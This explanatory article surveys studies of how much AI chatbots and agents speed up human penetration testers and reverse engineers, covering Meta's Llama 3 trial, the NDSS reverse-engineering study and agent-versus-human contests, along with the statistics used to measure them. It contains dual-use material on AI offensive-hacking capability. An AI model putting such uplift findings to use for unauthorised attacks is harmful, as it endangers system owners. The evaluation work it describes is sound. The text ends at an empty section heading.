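# How much faster AI assistants make human penetration testers

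## What penetration testers do and how a gain in speed is measured

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system, meant to find and document its weaknesses before criminals exploit them. Testers use much the same tools and techniques as criminals. Companies and public bodies hire specialist firms to run the tests or employ their own testers. Many testers now work with AI models, which suggest what to try, write code and, in newer products, run the attack tools themselves. The time this saves matters commercially because skilled testers are expensive and a test usually takes a week or two. The measured saving depends a good deal on which part of the work researchers time and how they count people who never finish.

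### The stages of a test

NIST, the US standards agency, describes four phases of penetration testing in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008). During planning, before anyone touches a target, the tester and the client agree on the rules, goals and scope (the systems the client has authorised the tester to attack), and management gives its approval. During reconnaissance, which NIST calls "discovery", the tester maps the target's machines, services and possible weak points and checks them against databases of known vulnerabilities. Software scanners automate this check. A person is much slower but may notice new or obscure weaknesses that a scanner misses.

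In the exploitation stage, the tester uses a suspected weakness to gain access or control, which also proves that the weakness is real. Reporting continues throughout the test, as the tester keeps logs and interim notes, and ends with a document that describes the weaknesses, rates the risk and suggests fixes. Each distinct weakness demonstrated and reported counts as one finding.

The stages repeat because an exploit often yields only partial access, and the tester then goes back to reconnaissance from the new position to look for the next way in. NIST calls this "an iterative process that leverages minimal access to gain greater access". A sequence of linked steps that must all succeed is called an attack chain. Attack chains matter for any claim about speed because help with one step saves little time if the tester is stuck at the next. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026)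 divides the work more finely, into six activities, and treats extending an attack chain and verifying a result separately.

Much of a penetration tester's job is planning and communication rather than hacking. The British government's role profile, UK Government Security's *Security Testing*, has three grades (associate, lead and principal), and its duties include scoping a test, explaining the business impact of the findings and coordinating the plan to fix them. NCSC, the British cybersecurity agency, sets rules for firms that test government and critical infrastructure. Its *CHECK Scheme Standard* makes a named team leader accountable for each test, with approved team members assisting. NIST describes the work as labour-intensive and says an annual test may be enough, given the cost and the risk of breaking something. Saving testers' time could therefore make tests cheaper or allow more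 of them.

### Hacking exercises and client work

Most experiments on speed use something simpler than a client's network, such as a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF). In a CTF, the player hacks a system to recover a hidden string, called the flag. The player knows the goal, knows that a solution exists, and can check an answer immediately.

Yu and colleagues write that testers on a client engagement, unlike CTF players, have to choose which weaknesses deserve attention, decide how far to follow a path, judge whether the evidence supports a reportable finding, and stay in scope throughout. A stolen password may be both a finding and the start of a new attack. Testers can always look further, so they stop when the time runs out, and researchers have no finishing time to measure as they do in a CTF. CTFs also usually don't require a report, so a speed gain in capturing flags is evidence about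 reconnaissance and exploitation but hardly any evidence about reporting.

There is some direct evidence that CTF challenges and live networks reward different things. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 in two scaffolds, the programs that supply a model with tools, memory and a work plan. On a standard set of CTF challenges, the scaffolds did about equally well, solving 48.6% and 45.9%. On a live university network, they scored 53.2 and 19.4 points. Each had only one run on the network, so luck may explain part of the gap, but the gap is large for two systems that performed so similarly on the CTF challenges.

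### Chatbots and agents

"AI assistance" covers two kinds of product. A chatbot assistant answers questions while the human runs every command, whereas an AI agent runs commands and tools itself, with or without human supervision. Yu and colleagues divide practice into four modes by how much the human hands over. In local assistance, the tester does the test and occasionally asks for a command or an explanation. In subtask delegation, the tester hands over one defined job at a time. In joint decision making, the human and the model work out the plan together. In goal-level delegation, the human sets the goal and the limits, and the model plans and carries out many steps in a row.

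The difference between a chatbot and an agent can affect a study's result more than any other factor. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), an agent solved each challenge in under an hour, including the harder ones that people with 2025 chatbots had almost never solved in eight hours. We therefore can't infer what agents do for a tester from a result about chatbots.

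Agents also make time harder to measure. A tester using a chatbot works for roughly all of the elapsed time, but one using an agent may start a job, read something else and come back, so elapsed time can exceed working time. Ordinary scanners already create a small gap between the two. Some of the professionals whom Lin and colleagues recorded started scans and returned later for the results, and the time they spent actively typing did not correlate with success. A study of speed should specify which of the two it timed, because elapsed time matters to a waiting client, while working time matters to the firm that pays the tester.

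### The speed ratio

The speed ratio S is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, so that 2 means twice as fast. The share of time saved follows directly. If a task took T hours before, it now takes T/S, and the saving as a share of T is

1 − 1/S.

A ratio of 1.4 means people saved 29% of the time, 2.2 means 55% and 4.1 means 76%. The savings grow more slowly as the ratio rises. An increase from 1 to 2 saves half the original time, and an increase from 2 to 4 saves only another quarter of it. A ratio below 1 means the AI slowed people down.

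A ratio for one stage does not apply to the whole test. If exploitation takes 10 hours of a 40-hour test and AI doubles the speed of exploitation alone, the whole test takes 35 hours, a ratio of 1.14. Even if exploitation took no time, the ratio would be only 1.33.

Averaging individual speedups can also suggest a gain where there is none. Suppose AI cuts one tester's time from two hours to one and raises another's from one hour to two. Their speedups, measured as time without AI divided by time with it, are 2 and 0.5. These average 1.25, although the pair spent three hours in total either way. Dividing the total times instead gives 1, the sensible answer here.

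Studies report gains in speed in at least three ways, which headlines tend to conflate. The simplest is the time taken to finish a fixed task. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by the research institute RAND that used this measure. It reports ratios of 2.2 for novices and 1.4 for more technical participants, neither statistically significant.

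Output in a fixed time is the natural measure for open-ended work. Yu and colleagues gave every tester eight hours and counted findings. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) relays two figures of this type from a contest on the training platform Hack The Box, where AI-assisted teams completed 1.4 and 4.1 times as many tasks as teams without AI in the same time. Completing 4.1 times as many tasks implies 76% less time per task only if everybody was still working productively when the contest closed. If a team ran out of ideas on the second day, AI would have added to its ability rather than saved it time, but the ratio counts that gain as speed.

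In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) graded what people had understood about a program and divided the points by the minutes spent. This measure can include people with partial solutions, but it also rewards stopping early. Someone who earns 2 points in 10 minutes and leaves has a higher rate than someone who earns all 8 in an hour.

Completion uplift is the increase in the share of people who finish a task when they have AI. If 40% finish without AI and 80% finish with it, the uplift is 40 percentage points. Measuring it requires no timing beyond a deadline. It also accounts for people who never finish, whom a speed ratio must leave out because they have no finishing time.

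### Finisher bias

Leaving out people who don't finish can reverse a result. For example, if ten people try a challenge without AI, with a limit of eight hours, four might finish, in 3 hours on average. If the same ten had AI instead, those four might finish in 2 hours, and four more might finish in 6. The average among finishers would then be (4 × 2 + 4 × 6) / 8 = 4 hours, up from 3. That is a speed ratio of 0.75, although nobody became slower. Finisher bias is this distortion from comparing times only among people who finished.

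| Whose time enters the average | Without AI | With AI | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishers only | 3 hours | 4 hours | 0.75 |
| The four who finish either way | 3 hours | 2 hours | 1.5 |
| All ten, non-finishers counted at the 8-hour limit | 6 hours | 4.8 hours | 1.25 |
| All ten, limit of 24 hours, no further finishers | 15.6 hours | 8 hours | 1.95 |

The ratio of 1.5 is the one most people mean when they ask how much faster AI makes a tester. A trial with separate groups cannot measure it, because each person works either with AI or without it, and researchers cannot tell which four of the eight people who finished with AI would also have finished without it.

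A simple fix is to record the time limit as the time for everyone who did not finish. The result is the average time people spend before they either succeed or reach the limit, and in the example it gives the correct direction for the effect. It is also a conservative estimate of the time a task needs, since a person who has not finished after eight hours needs more than eight. The weakness is that the ratio depends on the limit the researcher chooses, as the last two rows of the table show.

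Survival analysis includes people who don't finish without inventing a time for them. The method comes from medicine, where some patients are still alive when a trial ends, so their survival time is unknown. The analyst records each non-finisher as "more than eight hours" and plots the share of people still unfinished at each moment. If everybody in the example finishes at their group's average, then after two hours 40% of the people with AI are done and none of the people without it are. After three hours both groups are at 40%, and after six hours 80% are done with AI and 40% without. The median person finishes at six hours with AI and at some point beyond eight without it, a ratio of more than 1.33. The standard methods treat people who drop out early as if they were like those who carry on, but a tester who gives up after two hours has probably done so because the work was going badly.

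How much finisher bias matters depends on how many people fail. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a randomised trial of 96 programmers, 93 finished the task, so the bias could have had almost no effect. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) timed only completed tasks among 100 designers and product managers, and acknowledges that its AI tool also changed who completed them, so the two groups of finishers may not be comparable. Hacking tasks are hard and many people fail them, so studies of them are much closer to the second case. RAND's speed ratios also cover only the participants who completed a challenge.

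### Who gets the AI

Even the right measure can't show how much AI helps if the people with AI were better testers to begin with. Random assignment lets chance decide who gets the AI, so the groups differ in skill, motivation and everything else only by luck. RAND assigned its participants randomly, but Hack The Box did not. Its teams had registered as either human-only or AI-agent teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*.

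Random assignment reliably balances the groups only when they are large, and even then the group without AI may benefit from it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, lists several ways this can happen. Search engines now include AI in their results, participants without AI can use a commercial model after hours, and people who know each other talk. Each of these shrinks the difference between the groups' results and makes the AI look less useful than it is.

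In a crossover design, each participant works both with and without AI, so their results can be compared with their own. This suits a field in which experts are scarce and differ enormously. Because nobody can solve the same puzzle afresh twice, researchers need two equally difficult puzzles and have to vary their order. Basque and colleagues gave each participant two challenges in random order and switched off the AI for one of them, chosen at random. Scores earned without AI did not differ significantly between the two challenges. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) rotated its tasks among groups of programmers so that half the participants had the assistant for each task.

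Matched pairs are a compromise for studies with few participants and a single long task. Yu and colleagues sorted 40 testers into four levels of experience, paired people of similar background, and randomly assigned one of each pair to the AI group and the other to the group without AI. Each group had three testers of the highest level, ten of the next, six of the third and one of the lowest. Assigning each tester independently at random could easily have put most of the highly experienced testers in one group. However, matching balances only the traits the researchers matched on, and any other differences are still left to chance.

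### Why a race is not a measure of uplift

Some of the best-known figures in this field come from comparisons of AI agents with human testers. In 2024 XBOW, a company that makes an automated hacking system, had five professional testers attempt 104 newly written CTF challenges and ran its system on the same set. *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024), written by the company's founder, reports that the system and the best tester, who had more than 20 years of experience, each solved 85%. The system took 28 minutes, while the testers had 40 hours.

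The testers were allowed 40 hours, so dividing that by the system's 28 minutes, which gives about 86, does not measure how much faster the system was. They were told to solve as many challenges as they could, and de Moor gives no time for any single challenge or person. A tester who solved nearly everything by the second day and spent the remaining time on the hardest few would still be counted as taking 40 hours. The system's 28 minutes average only 16 seconds per challenge, so it presumably worked on many at once.

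Even with better timing, the comparison would not have measured uplift, because no human used the system. Uplift is the difference between a tester with AI and a similar tester without it, and of these XBOW had only the tester without AI. The system and the veteran each solved 85% of the challenges, but the totals don't show whether they solved the same ones. If they did, giving the veteran the system would have saved time without solving any more challenges. If they failed on different challenges, the two together might have solved all of them.

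Lin and colleagues ran a far more realistic contest and used the same scoring period for humans and AI. Ten professionals each spent up to ten hours attacking a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Several AI agents attacked the same network, including ARTEMIS, the researchers' own system, which directs a changing team of sub-agents. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers scored only the first ten. Points depended on how severe and how technically difficult each weakness was. One version of ARTEMIS came second with 95.2 points, behind a human with 111.4 and ahead of the other nine. Nine of its eleven submissions were valid.

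This measures output in a fixed time and fairly compares an agent with a person, but none of the testers had ARTEMIS to work with. Some details suggest that the results of a tester who did would be hard to predict from the scores. Eight of the ten humans found a serious weakness that required clicking through a graphical interface, but ARTEMIS missed it. ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the humans abandoned because their browsers would not load its page. A person with the agent might have found both, or might have spent the afternoon checking its false alarms.

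The agent's hourly cost also leaves out human labour. A member of the research team watched each agent the whole time, ready to stop it, so in this study an hour of agent work took at least an hour of somebody's attention. The widely quoted $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional, is for a cheaper version of ARTEMIS that came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Lin and colleagues caution that real penetration tests mostly last one to two weeks, that the university's IT staff knew about the attack and let through actions they would normally have blocked, and that ten people are too few for statistical tests.

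Both races used models that are now well behind the best. Newer models would presumably score higher, but the races would still lack a group of testers working with AI. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) lacks one too. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, on the two challenges that Basque and colleagues had given to people, and it describes its subject as autonomous agents "rather than human–LLM teams". To learn what AI does for a tester, one has to give it to some testers and withhold it from others. Yu and colleagues did that, and also let the same model attack the same network alone for the same eight hours, so testers with AI can be compared both with testers without it and with the model alone.

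## Meta's 2024 trial with 62 volunteers

In 2024, before releasing Llama 3 405B, a language model anyone could download, Meta tested whether it would make attackers faster or more capable. It recruited 62 employees to hack practice machines, first without the model and then with it as a chatbot assistant. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial alongside seven other risk assessments. The trial is a useful early baseline for how much a chatbot helped beyond a search engine, but a poor guide to how much faster AI makes a tester, mostly because everyone used the AI second.

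### Two machines, an hour each

Of 141 employees who volunteered, 97 were eligible and 62 completed both hours. Wan and colleagues split them into 31 experts and 31 novices based on self-reported experience. Qualifying experience for the expert group included professional penetration testing, CTFs that resemble it, and practical hacking certificates. Everyone else was classed as a novice, whatever their job. All participants, including the novices, had to know their way around a Linux terminal.

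The targets were two Linux machines from Hack The Box, Wifinetic and Antique. Users of the platform had mostly rated them in the three easiest of its ten difficulty categories. Participants had an hour to gain full administrative control of each machine. They received the target's network address but not its name, presumably so that they couldn't look up a published solution, and worked from a computer with the usual hacking tools installed.

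The volunteers could use a search engine throughout, and in the second hour they could also use an unmoderated version of Llama 3 405B. Nobody told them which model it was or how much to use it. They could copy text between the chat window and the terminal, but the model could not run anything itself.

Wan and colleagues divided each attack into four phases:

- **Network reconnaissance** ended when the participant had found the relevant services with a scan.
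- **Vulnerability identification** ended when they had found the right weakness or password.
- **Exploitation** ended when they ran their first command on the target as an ordinary user.
- **Privilege escalation**, the step from an ordinary user's rights to an administrator's, ended when they ran a command with full control.

Participants timed themselves. The study lead then checked their terminal records, corrected the times and struck out phases that did not meet the criteria. For example, someone who guessed the right service without first finding it in a scan got no credit for reconnaissance.

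### Small gains for novices, almost none for experts

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in phases completed with AI | 22% more (39, up from 32) | 6% fewer |
| Average time saved per phase, among phases the same person completed in both hours | 9 min 12 s | 1 min 44 s |
| p-value for the difference between the hours | 0.34 | 0.75 |

Neither group's result was statistically significant. The novices' 22% increase was also from a very low level, from about one phase each (32 phases among 31 novices) to about one and a quarter (39 phases). No novice completed the last phase in either hour.

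The time savings cover only phases that the same person finished both with and without AI. This largely avoids finisher bias but leaves few phases to compare. Novices completed 32 phases without AI, so their comparison can include at most 32. Experts could be slightly faster with AI and still complete fewer phases because the time figure leaves out any phase that an expert finished without AI but not with it.

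The savings can't be turned into speed ratios because Wan and colleagues do not report how long the phases took without AI. If a phase took a novice 20 minutes without AI, saving 9 minutes 12 seconds gives a ratio of 1.85. If it took 40 minutes, the ratio is 1.3. For experts, the same two times give ratios of 1.09 and 1.05.

Wan and colleagues add that the phases where novices were faster would not have taken them much longer without AI. An attacker who saves nine minutes but then gets stuck on a hard step has not broken in any sooner, and the model seems to have been least useful at the hard steps. One experienced participant found it good at weighing possible next moves but poor at picking specific exploits. Meta also tested the model as an agent, without human help, against a Windows server. It mapped the open services efficiently, but all its attempts at exploitation failed.

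Participants felt that the AI helped them more than the timings suggest. When surveyed, 22 of the 31 novices and 17 of the 31 experts said it had made them learn faster or more efficiently. The only statistically significant survey result was that 22 novices said the AI had made the work less mentally demanding. The time people saved was barely correlated with whether they said the AI had helped them reach their goals (0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlations with their answers on mental effort (0.13) and the usefulness of the suggestions (0.19) were only slightly stronger. With so few participants, none of these correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero.

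### How large an effect the trial could have detected

Wan and colleagues compared the two hours using a log-rank test, a standard tool of survival analysis. The test compares how many people complete a phase at each moment with the number expected if the two hours were equally productive. The novices' p-value of 0.34 means that if the two hours did not differ, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time.

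That is weak evidence of an effect, but it is not evidence that there was none. Wan and colleagues warn that success varied so much between people that only large effects could be detected. The standard sample-size formula for a log-rank test gives an idea of how large. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, a trial needs roughly

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln r)²

completed phases, where r is the factor by which AI raises the rate of completing them. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Novices completed 71 phases over the two hours, which gives an r of about 1.9. If people complete phases at a steady rate, r is the same as the speed ratio. So the AI would have had to make novices nearly twice as fast for the trial to detect it reliably, and if it had made them 1.5 times as fast, the chance of a significant result would have been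 only about 40%. The formula treats every phase as independent, although each person contributed several, so these numbers are only a guide.

Meta's main paper on the models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), summarises the result as "insignificant uplift", which is easy to misread as "hardly any uplift". Wan and colleagues call the uplift "negligible" in their main text, but in the appendix they correctly write that "sound conclusions cannot be drawn" on whether the AI, chance or some bias produced the differences. Meta had some reason to prefer the claim of negligible uplift, since it was about to release the model and a small effect made the release look safer.

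### Everyone used the AI second

Every participant in Meta's trial worked without AI first and then with it, usually after a break of five to ten minutes. Because Meta did not randomise this order, the effect of the AI is mixed up with anything else that changed between the first hour and the second, and recruiting more participants would not have fixed this. Differences between the two machines should matter little, because a randomly chosen half of each group started with Wifinetic and the other half with Antique.

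Practice probably helped participants in the second hour, since they had just spent an hour on a similar task with the same tools, but tiredness probably hurt their performance. Some early sessions also ran late, so people may have rushed to get to their next meeting.

Suppose using the AI changes the number of completed phases by *a*, and working in the second hour rather than the first changes it by *o*. The trial measures only *a* + *o*, which was 7 phases for novices. The AI contributed nothing if practice alone added 7 phases, but it contributed 12 if tiredness and haste reduced the total by 5. In a crossover design, half the participants would have used the AI first, and for them the difference between working with and without it would have been *a* − *o*. Averaging the differences for the two halves gives *a*, provided that using the AI first doesn't teach people something they carry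 into the hour without it.

Being watched may also have affected the timings. In one exchange that Wan and colleagues reproduce, the model took 37 seconds to write a reply of a few hundred words. Waiting for replies is a normal part of using a slow chatbot, but one participant reported letting the model finish only because the researchers might want the complete text, and would presumably have cut it off at work.

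Most later studies of this kind have avoided the order problem. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with researchers about 16 studies of what AI adds to human performance, in fields from biology to software. Fifteen were randomised trials that compared people using AI with a control group, and the median study had 110 participants.

The fixed order also undermines the comparison between the novices' 22% gain and the experts' 6% loss. Novices presumably had more to learn from an hour's practice than professionals did, so practice alone could produce this pattern. Seven of the 31 experts also did the AI hour on a later day because the chatbot had gone down, which gave them a rest the others did not get. Even with a better design, 62 people would be too few for this comparison. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled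 Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many participants as testing for the effect itself.

None of the 31 technically competent novices took full control of an easy machine within an hour, even with a search engine and Llama 3 405B to help. They had already practised for an hour, which should have made success more likely, so a large gain from the AI looks improbable for them. The same is true for the experts, because tiredness and haste would have had to cancel nearly all of the AI's benefit. Smaller gains are possible in either group, as is a modest slowdown among the experts.

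### How far the tools have moved

Llama 3 405B was weak at hacking by later standards. Working alone, the released version (Llama 3.1 405B) solved 7.5% of the 40 challenges in *Cybench* (2024), which come from professional-level CTF competitions. The hardest one it solved had taken the fastest human team nine minutes. The best model tested at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5%. By April 2026, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta's new model Muse Spark solved 65.4% on an average attempt, and Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 93% on a slightly smaller set of the same challenges. Part of the rise comes from more generous limits. The 2024 models had 15 steps per challenge, while Muse Spark had up to 24 hours, although it finished most of the challenges it solved within five hours.

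In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly found that models completed half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from just over a tenth in early 2024.

Progress on whole attack chains was slower at first. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a test of four models, including Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, on ten Hack The Box machines, the same kind of target as in Meta's trial. The models received detailed hints and ten attempts at each machine. They completed between 41% and 54% of the intermediate steps on average, but none fully took over a machine. Sperisen and colleagues found that newer agents did much better on RAND's attack chains.

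All of these scores come from models working alone. A better model should give better advice, and an agent can also carry out that advice, so the small differences measured in 2024 are very weak evidence of how much a tester gains now. Meta's list of cyber tests for Muse Spark doesn't include a trial with people. Aguirre and colleagues describe a RAND trial that tested 2025 chatbots with 157 participants and had a separate control group, which Meta's trial lacked.

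## A study of 48 people reading compiled programs with AI help

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code, the text its programmers wrote. A penetration tester may need it between reconnaissance and exploitation, when a target runs software that no vulnerability database covers. Vendors that don't release their source code account for 46.5% of the 1,635 vulnerabilities in a standard catalogue of those attackers have exploited, according to Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents reverse engineer programs.

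Reading compiled programs is slow because compiling, which turns source code into instructions for a processor, discards the names and comments that explained the code. A decompiler turns the instructions back into something resembling source code, but it can't restore those names and comments. For example, one decryption function came back as "sub_2609", with variables v4, v5 and v6, and somebody had to work out that it decrypts. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* that this work requires knowledge of file formats, processors, compilers, operating systems and the tricks programmers use to hinder analysis.

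### Two programs, one with AI

*Decompiling the Synergy*, which won a Distinguished Paper Award at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, draws on 109 hours of recordings of 48 people reading compiled programs. Half described themselves as experts and half as novices, but the novices were not beginners. They reported two years of experience on average, compared with six for the experts. Basque and colleagues recruited the participants during 2024 and 2025, mostly through their own contacts, and looked for people who had already used AI for reverse engineering.

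Each person worked on two programs, a server and a manager for encrypted files, each with 26 functions and about 450 lines of code. Each program protected a flag, as in a CTF, but participants had to write an explanation of how to get the flag instead of capturing it. They could read the programs in IDA Pro, a widely used decompiler, but could not run them.

Participants also had AI help for one of the two programs. They could right-click a function and ask the model to summarise it, identify a known algorithm, suggest names, explain a library function or look for vulnerabilities, and they could type questions into a chat window. The default model was GPT-4o, but participants could switch to GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini Pro, all from 2024 or earlier. They made 1,517 requests, 625 of them for summaries.

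Two researchers graded each write-up on seven points, such as naming an encryption algorithm or spotting a flaw, and gave an eighth point for a complete solution. They agreed on 753 of 768 decisions. Basque and colleagues call the points earned per minute the understanding rate. Most people were far from a full solution. Over both programs, experts averaged 4.8 points and novices 3.1, and both groups took a little over an hour per program.

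### Novices' rate doubled, but not evenly

Novices averaged 0.07 points per minute with AI and 0.04 without it. Basque and colleagues report a 98.55% improvement, presumably calculated from unrounded rates, since 0.07 is only 75% more than 0.04. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03), with an effect size of 0.38. They call this "medium", which fits a measure called Cliff's delta. On that measure, 0.38 means that a randomly chosen novice session with AI has a higher rate than a randomly chosen one without it about 69% of the time. They report no confidence intervals. With a p-value this close to the usual threshold of 0.05, an interval would probably have ranged from almost no gain to a very large one.

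The paper also gives 0.06 as the novices' rate without AI, which would shrink the gain to about 17%. But 0.06 is probably their average rate across all sessions, with and without AI, because the score printed beside it matches their average score across those sessions.

A doubled rate could mean that novices finished sooner, understood more, or both, so it is not necessarily a speed ratio of 2. The published averages for time and score can't show which happened because they mix sessions with and without AI.

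Basque and colleagues also conclude that AI brought novices up to expert level, because they found no significant difference between novices with AI and experts. That doesn't show that the groups were equal, and the novices' rates varied widely. Five of the ten people with the highest rates with AI were novices, but so were nine of the ten with the lowest. The top ten averaged 0.17 points per minute and the bottom ten 0.02. If the five fast novices were typical of the top ten, they contributed about half of the novice group's average. AI may have made a few novices very fast and helped many others little.

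### Experts gained on familiar code and lost time elsewhere

Experts' average rate rose only marginally with AI, and the difference was not statistically significant. The study may still have missed a modest gain, partly because it compared sessions with and without AI as if they came from different people. Comparing each person's own sessions with and without AI would probably have made such a gain easier to detect.

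The recordings show that experts with AI and experts without it spent significantly different amounts of time on six functions. Four of these contained well-known algorithms with public specifications, and experts with AI got through them about two to three times as fast as experts without it. The other two contained logic specific to the program, and experts with AI took at least three times as long on them. They also returned to one of these two, which handled requests to the server, up to 14 more times on average.

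By a rough calculation, these effects can cancel out. Participants spent about two and a half minutes on an average function. For a function of that length, recognising an algorithm 2.4 times as fast saves a minute and a half, while taking three times as long over a custom function adds five minutes. One slow function therefore cancels the time saved on about three fast ones. Some of the extra time may have been useful, however. EURECOM, a French research centre that took part in the study, writes that experts often put the time they had saved into the unfamiliar code. The experts did not become slower overall, unlike the experienced software developers in a trial by the AI evaluator METR.

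The model's own accuracy followed a similar pattern. It named known algorithms correctly 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. On the other functions, it was right 57% of the time, compared with 65% for people, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### How false leads cost time

Of the 96 write-ups, 20 contained at least one mistaken claim about the program, but people without AI wrote half of those. Basque and colleagues traced only three of the 20 to a flaw that the model had invented. EURECOM wrote in its summary that people pursued false ideas from the AI in about 20% of sessions. It apparently counted all the mistakes as the model's.

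The three cases went much the same way:

1. The participant asked the model to look for vulnerabilities in a function of the server program.
2. The model reported a buffer overflow, a common kind of memory error, that did not exist.
3. The participant could not run the program to check, so ruling out the flaw meant reading more code. Each of the three spent more than three times the average time on the function in question.
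4. The participant accepted the flaw and described it in the write-up.

According to the conference slides for *Decompiling the Synergy*, all three also submitted a wrong solution early. This probably mattered more than the time lost on the function. Tripling the time spent on a function of average length adds five or six minutes, or less than 20 minutes for the three people together, out of roughly 50 hours of work with AI. Stopping early with the wrong answer shortens the session but wastes all of it. On a client's network, a tester can often find out sooner that an exploit doesn't work by trying it.

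Only 34 of the 1,517 requests used the button for finding vulnerabilities, and three of those 34, roughly one in eleven, led to a false vulnerability in a write-up. This count leaves out any false leads that people pursued and then dropped.

People who asked the AI for vulnerabilities more often tended to understand less of the program (a correlation of −0.35). The answers may have misled them, or they may have asked because they were already stuck.

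### Early summaries went with faster work

Eleven participants usually made all their AI requests about a function during their first visit to it. They averaged 0.13 points per minute, against 0.08 for everyone using AI, and nine of them were in the top ten. The top and bottom ten did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI, but the bottom ten asked it twice as many questions per function they queried (3.4 against 1.7). The bottom ten also used it more on long functions, where its answers seem to have been less useful.

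The most common helpful sequence was to ask for a summary and then rename the function by hand. People who named more things themselves understood more of the program, but using more names from the model was not linked to better understanding. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name forces readers to decide what the function does, while readers who accept the model's name skip this step.

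This is weak evidence that asking early makes people faster, because participants chose when to ask. Someone who understands a function on the first visit has no reason to ask about it again, whatever their strategy. A fairer test would randomly assign some people to use the AI only at the start.

### A second experiment, with small models

Some analysts can't send a program to a commercial AI service because the program is confidential or their network has no internet connection. In *REx86*, Lea, Ghawaly and colleagues (2025) tested two models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card. One was a standard programming model, and the other, also called REx86, was the same model with extra training on processor instructions. Students on a malware course had three hours to work out the purpose of a harmless program the researchers had written to resemble malware.

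Of the students with REx86, 53% succeeded, against 31% with the standard model and 33% without AI. REx86's completion uplift over working without AI was 20 percentage points, but with only 43 students, nine of them in the group without AI, the differences were not significant. One more success in that group would have raised its rate by 11 points. Lea and colleagues also excluded 17 students who had done poorly in earlier assignments, including some whom AI might have helped most. The paper does not report solving times.

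Students with the standard model did no better than students without AI, even though they had both its comments on the code and a chat window.

### What newer agents change

In October 2026, Doria and colleagues published a test of nine newer models, working alone as AI agents, on the same two programs. The agents used the same decompiler as the human participants and could not run the programs either. Each agent attempted each program five times. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 matched the ten best humans, meaning the data ruled out a score more than one point lower.

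| | Ten best humans | Three best agents |
|---|---|---|
| Server: average score out of 7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Server: average time | 75.0 min | 10.5 min |
| File manager: average score out of 7 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| File manager: average time | 46.6 min | 11.1 min |

The agents were 7.2 times as fast as the human group on the server and 4.2 times as fast on the file manager, but these figures compare agents with humans and don't measure how much AI help speeds humans up. It is also slightly unclear who was in the human group. Doria and colleagues describe it as unassisted, but they also say they ranked all 48 participants on each program, and many of those had AI. The programs' source code was public before the developers finished training some of the models, so the training data may have included it.

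On the server, the agents reread code much less than the best humans did: 8% of their visits to functions were to ones they had already seen, compared with 86% for the humans. People reread code because they forget it or understand it better later. An agent can keep a small program in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. Models in the older experiment couldn't do this because its buttons sent them one function at a time.

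Because of this difference, some of the older models' weakness in the NDSS study may have come from the tool around them rather than the models themselves. When Doria and colleagues gave Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model, the whole decompiled server program at once, its score rose from 3.2 to 6.8, level with the best humans.

The NDSS results are now a poor guide to how much time a tester can save on a small program. Experts gained little from a model that could explain familiar algorithms but had trouble with long or unusual functions. The best agents can now explain the whole program as well as the strongest participants could, so experts could plausibly gain a good deal too. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with people using these agents.

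Larger programs are still much harder. Vals AI wrote 19 programs from scratch, so the models could not have seen them in training. The programs averaged about 17,000 lines, nearly 40 times as long as those in the NDSS study, and Vals AI protected many versions of them against analysis. In results from September 2026, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed all six tasks for 66% of the versions of the network programs, but for only 8% of the imitation malware and none of the games. Some programs are also too long for a model to read all at once. Doria and colleagues found that the decompiled code of 39% of a sample of Windows applications would not fit even into a context window of a million tokens (short pieces of text).

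Models newer than GPT-4o still produce false leads. The software company Quesma tested models on finding hidden backdoors in compiled programs. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, found them 49% of the time, and most of the models often reported backdoors in clean programs. Later models may do better, but a tester who is responsible for a finding will still want to check it.

The time this takes could decide how much the agents are worth. If a person would need T minutes alone, the agent needs A minutes, and checking its answer takes C minutes, the speed ratio is

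T / (A + C).

For the server program, T is 75 and A is 10.5. Ten minutes of checking would give a ratio of 3.7, and 30 minutes a ratio of 1.9. For the file manager, which the best humans understood faster than the server program, 30 minutes of checking would give a ratio of only 1.1.

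## RAND's trial of 157 people and its rerun with an AI agent

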